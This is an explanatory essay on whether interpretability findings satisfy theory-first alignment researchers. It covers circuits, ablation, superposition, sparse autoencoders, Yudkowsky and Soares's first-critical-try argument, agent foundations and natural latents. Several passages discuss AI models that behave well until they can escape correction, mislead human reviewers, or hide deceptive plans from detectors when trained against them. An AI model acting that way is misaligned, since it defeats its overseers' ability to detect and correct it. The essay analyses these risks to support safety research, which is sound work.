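# Whether theory-first alignment researchers would accept interpretability findings as principled understanding

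## What interpretability finds and what theory-first researchers want

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Most current systems are neural networks, which developers train rather than program. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, and for the most part nobody can say what any given weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by working back from a trained network's weights and internal activity to the computations that produce its behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as translating those computations into algorithms that people can follow.

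Some alignment researchers doubt that interpretability research, however well it goes, will provide the knowledge that safety requires. These theory-first researchers think alignment needs a general theory before, or at least alongside, experiments on existing models. Many are glad that interpretability research exists, but they may not accept its results as principled understanding, which means knowledge of why a system behaves as it does that is good enough to predict its behavior in conditions nobody has tested yet.

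### A circuit of three neurons

A neuron in one of these networks multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. In a common design, it replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

In a hypothetical chatbot, neuron A has activation 1 when the user's message is in French and 0 otherwise. Neuron B does the same for yes-or-no questions. Neuron C adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, so C = max(0, A + B − 1). The score for "Oui" as the first word of the reply is five times C's activation, plus 1 point that the rest of the network contributes for every message.

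| Message | A | B | C | Score for "Oui" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| English question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

"This text is French" is a feature, a property of the input or of the network's processing that the network represents internally. The three neurons and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, here a logical AND.

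Real circuits can be about as legible as this one, at least in places. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out much of this vocabulary, describes circuits in an image classifier called InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The network also has families of curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation, which it builds from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer.

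### Testing the account

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this sort of reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and test the guess. The paper acknowledges that researchers have often skipped the testing and reported hypotheses as conclusions.

Suppose a researcher studies the chatbot using only questions. Then B is always 1, C always equals A, and the description "C detects French" fits every observation. The description is false, but watching the network answer more questions won't reveal the error.

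An intervention experiment can distinguish whether C computes AND or merely detects French. The researcher changes a part of the network while it runs and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If the researcher forces B to 0 on a French question, the score for "Oui" should drop from 6 to 1 if C computes AND, and stay at 6 if C merely detects French. Researchers call this removal ablation. In a related experiment, patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. If C computes AND, copying B's activation from a French question into the run on a French statement should raise the score from 1 to 6. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is", into which a researcher patches activations from the same prompt about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched part carries whatever distinguishes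 the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test for what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

A researcher can also edit the weights. If they change C's constant from −1 to 0, the AND account implies that the chatbot will lean towards "Oui" after any French message and after any yes-or-no question in English. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits falsifiable because they allow predictions like this one. They also set all the weights of the curve detectors by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got units that behaved much like the originals.

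In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn such tests into scores. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate a part. Ablating B removes 5 of the 6 points on the French question, so B scores 5/6. Sufficiency is the share that remains when researchers keep only the circuit active and replace everything else with reference values. This is also 5/6 if those values add nothing. The survey has a separate test for completeness, which is how much of the behaviour the account covers. In the chatbot, the account leaves out one of the six points, which comes from somewhere nobody has examined.

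Interventions can mislead too. If the network has a backup for B, removing B will change little even though the network was using it. An ablated network is also in a state that training never produced, so it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

### More features than neurons

Each neuron in the invented chatbot has a single meaning, which is an important simplification. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the real network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated features.

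For example, the chatbot could represent a third feature, "this message contains a DNA sequence", without another neuron if A is +1 for French and −1 for DNA. One later neuron can then recover "French" as max(0, A), and another can recover "DNA" as max(0, −A). The scheme fails only when a message is in French and also contains a DNA sequence, because the two contributions cancel to 0 and neither feature can be recovered.

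*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement. If each feature is independently present with probability *p*, storing both gives an expected squared error of 2*p*², whereas storing French perfectly and always reading DNA as absent gives an error of *p*. At *p* = 1%, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing the neuron makes the error fifty times smaller. This depends on the cut-off at zero. With it, the later neurons recover about 99% of each feature's variance at *p* = 1%, approaching 100% as the features get rarer, whereas a purely linear readout never recovers more than half.

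Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does find solutions of this kind. They trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but represented more than two, with some interference, when the features were rare. The case is weaker for large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network that has more neurons than it needs.

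The AND account of the chatbot passed every test above, but it fails on a French yes-or-no question that quotes a DNA sequence. A is 0 and B is 1, so C is 0 and the score for "Oui" stays at 1, while the account predicts 6. Only one message in ten thousand is in French and contains DNA, so a researcher testing on ordinary messages would probably never notice the failure. A researcher who knew how A stores its two features could have predicted it without running the network. Much of the argument between interpretability and theory-first researchers is about how often interpretability findings make this kind of prediction possible.

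Finding out what neuron A stores requires unmixing the neurons, and the best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For neurons A and B, the dictionary might hold three features: French as (1, 0), DNA as (−1, 0) and question as (0, 1). The activity (1, 1) then comes out as "French plus question". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including features for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA.

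The dictionary does not necessarily list the network's own features. In its standard form, training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the entries in use. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength, representing (1, 1) as French plus question adds a penalty of 0.2. A fourth entry of length 1 along the diagonal, "French question", could represent the same activity at strength √2, for a penalty of about 0.14. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours listing "French question" as a feature, even though the network keeps the two properties apart. Sharkey and colleagues, who work in interpretability themselves, call this problem composition and count it among the reasons to doubt that sparser descriptions are more interpretable. They also concede that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and they want firmer theoretical foundations.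 Theory-first researchers make a similar complaint.

Interpretability researchers set themselves demanding standards. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, someone can read the feature from the network's activity better than by guessing. At the fifth, changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. At the sixth, the account predicts how changes that weren't used to construct it will affect both the network's internals and its behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, similarly requires, as part of its definition, that a mechanistic explanation be predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. On paper, this standard is close to principled understanding, but it is still unclear how many findings meet it and how far new examples can differ from the original ones before the predictions fail.

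### Who wants a theory, and of what

The theory-first camp has at least three parts, and they do not want the same thing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers will have to get a sufficiently powerful AI right on the first critical try, because they won't be able to correct mistakes afterwards, and that current knowledge of neural networks is far from sufficient for that. If shown the chatbot circuit, they would presumably ask whether anyone had predicted the DNA failure.

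Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agents, abstraction and reasoning are, independent of any particular AI system. Some of its researchers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent-foundations mathematician could accept every number in the table above and still object that it leaves out the interesting part, which is why a network would come to treat "question" as a unit at all and what would have to be true of the chatbot for it to have a goal.

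The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, wants explanations that a computer could find and check. Its central idea is the heuristic argument, an estimate reached by explicit reasoning that is weaker than proof and can be revised when someone notices new structure. For example, if 1% of messages are in French and 10% are yes-or-no questions, a feature that is active on French yes-or-no questions should be active on about 0.1% of messages. That estimate would need revising if French speakers turned out to ask more such questions than other people. The Center cares whether these estimates are accurate, but it does not require that a human reader find the reasoning illuminating. Most interpretability researchers and much of the theory-first camp disagree with it on that point.

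People on all sides tend to conflate three questions: whether interpretability is worth doing, whether it yields principled understanding, and whether such understanding would suffice for safety. A theory-first researcher can say yes to the first without conceding the others. Even principled understanding might not suffice for safety, since someone could know exactly why a model deceives its users and still not know how to train one that doesn't. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

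The dispute over principled understanding is the hardest of these to state precisely, partly because "understanding" is a broad term. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Either is enough, so someone who knows that C's activation raises the score for "Oui", and can make the chatbot more agreeable in French by turning C up, meets the definition without knowing what A and B do. But a theory-first researcher has no reason to call that understanding principled.

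The two sides disagree on four points. The first is whether description and theory differ in kind. On one view, a catalogue of circuits is like natural history, in that it carefully describes particular specimens without general laws to explain them, and adding more circuits doesn't change that. The other view is that theories develop from such catalogues.

Interpretability findings may also lack generality, since an account of one network might not apply to the next. Interpretability researchers often hope for universality, the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues find decent support for a weak version, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, and less for a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. The usual test case is small networks that learn modular addition.

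An interpretability finding is incomplete when it leaves part of a model's behavior unexplained, and in large language models that part is substantial. It may be harmless, or it may contain the one mechanism that matters for safety.

The last point is whether what researchers learn transfers to more capable systems. Interpretability findings all come from networks that already exist, but theory-first researchers worry most about a system that nobody has built yet.

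## What Yudkowsky and Soares ask of an explanation

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one chance to align an AI that can overpower them, and most of what they demand of an explanation follows from that. The best-known version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can learn and solve problems as broadly as people can.

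### The first critical try

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, or at least make sure that nobody corrects it.
2. Developers can't learn from that failure, because they don't survive it or no longer have control.
3. Their evidence beforehand therefore comes from systems that had no real chance of doing this.
4. The first system that does have the chance will differ from those. It is more capable, it has options they lacked, and if it understands its situation it has a reason to behave well until it can use those options.
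5. Confidence in the new system therefore has to rest on knowing why the earlier ones behaved well, and on that reason still holding.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have only a 5% chance of doing so, so the developers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the model's later use. If the model would misbehave only when it could get away with it, and no test offers a real opportunity, the clean record is no evidence of how it would behave when it had one. Tests of the hypothetical chatbot that failed on French questions containing DNA missed a similar case, but one more test with such a question would have exposed the failure. Exposing this model would require giving it a real opportunity, and the resulting failure would be the catastrophe itself.

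In *On how various plans miss the hard bits*, Soares (2022) expects the dangerous system to be very different. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. He compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of what people can now do also came from culture and textbooks, not from genes. Soares expects some of an AI's later gains to come from outside training in the same way, where training can't correct them.

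Some people have told Soares that they will change their minds if language models turn out to be mysteriously hard to align. He answers that his view doesn't predict this, or much additional evidence of any kind before the sharp left turn. This follows from his premises, but it is uncomfortable, because good results from current models then count for little against his view.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that developers must get the critical try right, but thinks Yudkowsky slides from this to a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Weaker systems can fail in related ways at lower stakes, and researchers can study those failures. This distinction seems right, and it limits what Yudkowsky's argument proves. Experiments on weaker systems may teach a great deal, but developers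 can't infer that the dangerous system is safe merely because the weaker ones passed. Someone has to explain which lessons carry over and why, and an explanation that doesn't help with this is of limited use on the critical try, however accurate it is about the model it came from.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, and supposes that people who had it could build an aligned superintelligence within months. In most fields, people would learn such methods by failing repeatedly.

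### What a deep theory would provide

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, illustrates the knowledge he thinks is missing. Its characters live in a world where people want to send a rocket to the Moon but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. Alfonso assumes that the remaining problems are practical ones, such as engines and weather. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that even if the rocket worked perfectly, nobody would know where to point it, and that it would miss if they pointed it at the Moon in the sky. Her institute studies the simpler question of how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever.

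Newton's physics answers that question in a few lines. A cannonball fired level with the ground falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. Over a distance *d*, the Earth's surface drops away from a straight line by about *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, roughly 6,370 km. The two drops match when *d* = √(2 × 6,370,000 × 4.9), or about 7,900 metres. So with no air to slow it, a ball travelling at 7.9 km per second would keep falling without getting closer to the ground. This is more than ten times the speed of any cannonball in Newton's day. The calculation uses ordinary measurements, and the theory justifies applying them at a speed nobody had tried.

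Beth says that everyone, herself included, is confused about trajectories, and that they need to become less confused before arguing about the details of the rocket. She isn't asking for a proof that the rocket will arrive. In this analogy, a catalogue of circuits is something like a parts list for the engine. Someone could have a complete and correct list and still not know where the rocket will go. But the analogy assumes that minds have something like laws of motion, and the dialogue gives little reason to believe they do. If intelligence is more like digestion than like orbits, there may be no compact theory of it.

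In the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI alignment to alchemy. Alchemists had recipes that worked, including some for strong acids, but they didn't know why they worked, so they couldn't tell that turning lead into gold was a different kind of goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment research is at a similar stage, with useful tricks and hopeful plans but no good account of why any of the plans should work on a system much more capable than its makers.

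### Knowing about a bad plan without being able to remove it

*AGI Ruin* applies this to interpretability in points 25 to 27. The next six points concern checking what an AI produces and how alien its thinking may be. Yudkowsky first writes that nobody knows what is going on inside the enormous tables of numbers that make up a model, and that a graph of where the model directs its attention doesn't help if the question is whether it was planning to kill people.

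Leading AI developers and interpretability researchers largely concede that AI models are poorly understood. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, admits in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it makes the choices it does. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Yudkowsky and Soares quote his response in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book.

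Yudkowsky's next point would apply even if the ignorance ended. If a tool reveals that a moderately capable model is planning to kill its developers, they can refuse to run it, but they still don't know how to build a stronger model without such a plan. A less careful company may build that stronger model two years later. Yudkowsky perhaps undervalues detection. A well-documented case might persuade the other company, or a government, to stop, and it would give researchers a dangerous model to study experimentally.

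Yudkowsky objects to training the model until the tool no longer finds the plan, because training against a detector of bad thoughts favours changes that make the thoughts harder to detect as well as changes that remove them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models plan to deceive their developers, and that a detector flags 96 of the 100 and no honest models. If the developers discard every flagged model, they keep 904, of which 4, or about 0.4%, are deceptive. If they instead retrain each flagged model until it is no longer flagged, and this removes the plan in three cases out of four and hides it in the rest, 72 models lose the plan and 24 still have it. All 1,000 models then pass the detector, but 28 of them, or 2.8%, are deceptive.

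Developers can avoid the worst of that problem by keeping the detector out of training and using it only as a check, provided they don't respond to each alarm by adjusting their methods and trying again until the alarm stops. If they do, they are still selecting for models that get past the detector, only more slowly. With an explanation of why the plan arose, they could instead change the cause and then use the detector to see whether the change had worked.

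*AGI Ruin* also argues that inspecting an AI's outputs won't make up for not understanding its internals. An AI that is better than people at some task will consider options they don't think of, and its plans will have effects too complicated for a reviewer to trace. If it understands its situation, it can also choose outputs that mislead the reviewer. Yudkowsky also expects its concepts to be alien, so someone who could work out what the numbers inside it represent might still find nothing they recognised. This would be a problem for any method that ends by giving features names such as "this text is French", because the names would be least informative for concepts that people don't share, and a very capable AI might rely on those most.

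### Why they support the research anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless think interpretability research is worth funding. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they recall telling a major philanthropic foundation, about a decade earlier, to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to, and they would still give that advice. They liked the field partly because established researchers could move into it and an outside funder could tell good work from bad, which was much harder with their own kind of research.

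Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, likewise says that he has long publicly supported interpretability and still does. He ranks it among the best research that many people can pursue in small steps. His worry is that someone who understands how a model works may also see how to make it more capable. He guesses that the field isn't close to such insights yet and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expects that a field successful enough to matter strategically would find serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe, and he wants researchers to stop publishing before then. Given this worry, he evidently thinks interpretability findings could be powerful, though someone could use a finding to build a better model without learning what goals that model will have.

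His 2022 post spells out what it would take for interpretability to solve what he regards as the hard problem, which is directing an AI at a chosen goal in a way that survives the sharp left turn. Soares sets three conditions:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that has been through the turn.
- The AI happens to have a design that makes it easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
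- The tools give such deep understanding of this alien mind that developers can use it to do the aiming.

He is sceptical of all three, and expects interpretability to play a smaller part, strengthening another plan once somebody has one. The condition about the AI's design doesn't concern the quality of explanations, because researchers could understand an AI perfectly and still discover that nobody can aim it.

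Soares is clearest about his doubts that the tools will keep working when he discusses another proposal, in which developers train a second system to report what the first one knows. He imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. Before long the observer can tell what an animal is seeing. Then one lineage of primates invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner that decoded vision doesn't help decode thoughts about topology. If the second system does keep up with the first, it must be very capable itself, and the developers then need a reason to trust its reports. How far tools carry over from weaker models to stronger ones is partly an empirical question, but Soares is worried about a larger jump than any that researchers have been able to study.

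Soares also criticizes the field's aims. He wrote in 2022 that nobody seemed to be seriously aiming to understand minds well enough to rebuild the first AGI to be steerable in the time left. In his view, the field had chosen easier targets, and its progress was consistent with never reaching the harder one. He said that if ambitious interpretability researchers took on the sharp left turn, he would count it as a real attempt at the central problem, even if he had little hope of its success. He already counted the work of John Wentworth as such an attempt, though he doubted that its main hypothesis was true. Wentworth, an independent researcher, was looking for a format that the concepts of any mind would share, the idea behind what he now calls natural latents.

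Soares has no finished theory to offer as an alternative. He says that a few researchers supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are working on poorly understood aspects of cognition that might clarify the hard problem. At the previous decade's rate of progress, he expected such work to take about a century to yield an understanding of minds sufficient for alignment, the same standard he applied to interpretability.

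### Deep Blue and the wrong answer about 9.11

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an adequately understood AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say that its engineers could have given the entire meaning of every number in the program, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its play. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it would need to be to tackle the big problems in AI, and they say it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had. They admit that they didn't calculate the second figure, and they give no method for the first, so both are best read as ways of saying "very far". They attribute part of the shortfall to neglect. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people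 and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of progress shows what they think is still missing. In 2024, many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which sentences and words most strongly activated each position in a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model chose 9.11, the researchers looked up its most active positions. Several had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

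Yudkowsky was at the demonstration and writes that he started applauding as soon as it was over, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. The result is good by interpretability researchers' own standards, since it identified a cause and confirmed it by intervening. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program. A summary such as "dates" also records an association, as when biochemists say that a protein may be implicated in Parkinson's disease. It doesn't establish that the position means dates and nothing else. The demonstration also brought nobody closer to knowing how language models converse like people, which no AI could do in the preceding decades.

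They also complain that researchers understand AI at the wrong level of abstraction. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds doesn't want to hear about quantum fields, even though quantum fields do, in a sense, account for everything the differential does. This complaint seems slightly at odds with the Deep Blue comparison, because a list of what every number means sounds like the sort of low-level account they consider insufficient. Presumably the comparison still holds because Deep Blue's engineers understood both levels. They knew that the program searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, and they knew what each number contributed to that process. A complete set of labels for a language model's neurons would be much less useful if nobody knew what larger procedure the neurons were carrying out.

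### Predicting an AI in advance

In mid-October 2026 Yudkowsky posted a test that depends less on what counts as a meaning: whether researchers have learned enough about an AI's thinking to predict it. He was apparently responding to Nick Cammarata's argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers could do that and still fail the test. For example, someone could label all three neurons in the hypothetical chatbot and still be surprised by its response to the French question that mentions DNA.

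An obvious objection is that no explanation could meet their standard. A large model's behaviour depends on an enormous number of interacting parts and on whatever it encounters, and there may be no quicker way to find out exactly what it will do than to run it. An explanation detailed enough to reproduce every output would then be about as complicated as the model. Researchers also couldn't predict every decision of an AI cleverer than they are, because anyone who could do that could make equally clever decisions themselves.

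But Deep Blue would fail that version of the test too. If its engineers could have worked out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov without a computer. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that someone can be unsure of every move Kasparov will make against a weak opponent and still be confident that Kasparov will win. So he is unlikely to want a forecast of every word a model will write.

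Coarser predictions would be enough for most purposes. Deep Blue's engineers could predict that it would play legal moves and try to win, and that it would give up a bishop more readily if they lowered the value it placed on bishops. Similar predictions about a language model might be that it will lie about its mistakes when nobody can check, or that a certain kind of training will hide a habit without removing it. Newton's theory is coarse in the same way, since it predicts the cannonball's path but not the motion of each atom in it.

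A coarse prediction can also be too easy. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, someone who knows nothing about its internals can predict a refusal every time and be right 99% of the time. To show understanding, researchers would have to choose cases, such as the chatbot's DNA question, where their account of the mechanism leads to a different prediction than the model's past behaviour does, and write down their prediction before running the model.

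Some coarse predictions are also very hard to get right. "This model will never deceive its operators" is much shorter than a list of the model's future outputs, but it covers every situation the model might meet, including those in which deception would succeed. A single mechanism the researchers overlooked could make it false.

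## What mathematicians of agency say circuits leave out

Researchers can't check the claim "this model will never deceive its operators" against a circuit diagram unless they know what deception looks like inside a network. Deceiving someone involves at least a belief, a goal and a plan, and nobody has a definition of these that applies to a list of neurons and weights. Agent foundations researchers don't expect the discovery of more circuits to provide these definitions. Will Petillo, introducing an interview with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, says that the question of what it means for an AI to have "goals" is vague enough for anyone to discuss, but that this vagueness also makes it intractable.

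For example, it isn't obvious whether the three-neuron chatbot has the goal of answering French questions with "Oui". Its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of giving exactly the replies it gives, but a thermostat or a stone has a goal in that sense too. Kosoy raises this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had concluded from similar reasoning that nobody can infer a system's goals from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, but thinks it will take a theory to establish which systems are agents and of what kind. A circuit diagram adds information about how the chatbot arrives at its replies, but someone still has to decide which arrangements of parts count as pursuing a goal.

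### Agents inside the world they act on

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the questions a theory of agents should answer. They start from a model they feel they do understand, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, rules out those that conflict with its observations, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. An environment described by a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so one with a description 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.

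AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on. Because the AI is smaller than the world, it can't hold a full model of it. It may build a more intelligent successor, which it then has to trust, and its own parts may work against each other. It also has to compare actions even though it will take only one of them and may be able to work out in advance which one.

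Demski and Garrabrant show how this last difficulty can lead an agent to take a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill instead. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The second half of P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

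A complete circuit diagram of this agent would show every step working as designed, and someone who had it could predict that the agent would take the $5. But the mistake is in how the designer defined "what would happen if I took the $10", and fixing it requires a better definition.

Another problem Demski and Garrabrant describe is closer to what interpretability researchers look for. Training searches through possible networks, and the network it finds may itself search for things that score highly on some objective, which may not be the one the developers intended. Demski and Garrabrant call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They concede that "search" and "optimization" are ambiguous, and include any algorithm that can be "naturally interpreted" as working to find something that scores highly. A researcher would need a more precise definition to determine whether a particular network is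 a mesa-optimizer.

Mathematicians of agency claim that people currently think about agency with the wrong basic concepts, and that developers who still had those concepts when they built very powerful systems would be in a bad position. They hope better concepts would help developers analyse what is inside their systems, so they see the theory partly as an aid to interpretability. The claim is modest but hard to test, because they deliberately don't connect each puzzle to a particular way in which AI might fail. They don't, for example, expect a future AI to lose money by taking the wrong bill.

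Mathematicians have since made some progress on the puzzles. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that try to predict their own actions the same way they predict everything else they observe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that is part of the universe it models and treats its own actions as evidence about what will follow. Both papers are about ideal agents, and more work is needed to say what either implies for a trained network.

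### Theorems about every agent of a kind

The goal of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan. She argues that without a theory, nobody can be confident about how experimental results extend to new scales, architectures and algorithms. With a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, then check whether the real system meets them. Cryptographers already work this way, and their proofs don't protect a user who breaks the assumptions, for example by using a birthday as a password.

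The theorems Kosoy wants would hold across a class of environments. Learning theorists often put a limit on an agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. Some classes of environment make this impossible. Suppose an agent must choose once between two doors. Behind one it earns a point a day forever, and behind the other it earns nothing forever. The left door is the good one in environment 1, and the right door is the good one in environment 2. Over *T* days, an agent that goes left with probability *p* loses an average of (1 − *p*)*T* points in environment 1 and *pT* in environment 2. Its average loss is therefore at least *T*/2 in one of them, and it can't learn from the mistake because it never gets to choose again. Kosoy calls such irreversible outcomes traps. Yudkowsky's first critical try is a trap for the developers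 in much the same sense.

A guarantee of this kind would cover any agent that met its assumptions, whatever its weights, whereas a circuit describes one network. It could also indicate how much data an AI would need to learn what people value. But it is far from obvious that a large language model would meet the assumptions of the theorems proved so far. Kosoy lists later results from the programme, including regret bounds for agents whose models allow a whole set of probabilities for the outcome of each decision.

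Kosoy also argues for studying agency this broadly. If researchers don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. An AI that has it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and a phenomenon developers can't explain is likely to make them miss. This second inference seems too hasty. Dog breeders understood very little about the minds of dogs and still got roughly the animals they wanted, though they could try again with each litter. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda will lead to a solution, but less sure that it will do so in time.

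### Natural latents

Wentworth's programme has the most to do with interpretability. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he argues that researchers need to understand abstraction before they can do interpretability that generalises. He thinks neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings because researchers have chosen the wrong unit. On his account, they treat neurons, or directions in the network's activity, as the units of meaning mainly because these are easy to measure, and when the meanings come out muddled, they conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated. He wants a theory to replace their guess about the unit.

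He and David Lorell have worked out a first piece of one. It concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. One observer might be a person and the other an AI. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent translates into Bob's terms, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his latent could work out the value of hers.

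Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, each with equal probability, and someone flips it 1,000 times. The latent is the coin's bias, and the data come in two parts, the first 500 flips and the last 500. A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the two parts of the data are independent. To someone who doesn't know the bias, one head raises the probability of heads on any other flip from 50% to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. To someone who knows that the bias is 70%, the probability is 70% whatever the other flips were.
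- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the latent. Someone who sees only one half can check whether most of its flips were heads. If the bias is 70%, the chance of 250 or fewer heads in 500 flips is less than one in a billion billion.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also makes the two parts independent. When the conditions hold exactly, Alice's latent can be read from either part, and the two readings always agree. Given Bob's latent, the parts are independent, so the readings are too. Independent readings can always agree only if neither varies, so once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's is too.

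They also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. If her latent were the coin's bias together with the result of the first flip, it would still make the halves independent. But Bob might use the bias alone as his latent, and the first flip can't be recovered from that. He could even use the entire second half, because once it is known, the first half can't help predict it. So Alice has the guarantee only if her latent can be worked out from the second half alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work it out from the first half alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

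In most interesting cases the conditions hold only approximately. If the coin could have any bias between 0 and 100%, 500 flips would typically determine it only to within about 4 percentage points, so the two halves would give similar estimates but not identical ones. Wentworth and Lorell work through a version with two batches of 1,000 flips, where every bias is equally likely and an observer tries to predict whether a batch has more heads or tails. After seeing one batch, the observer has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other (a fair coin toss has one bit). Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch.

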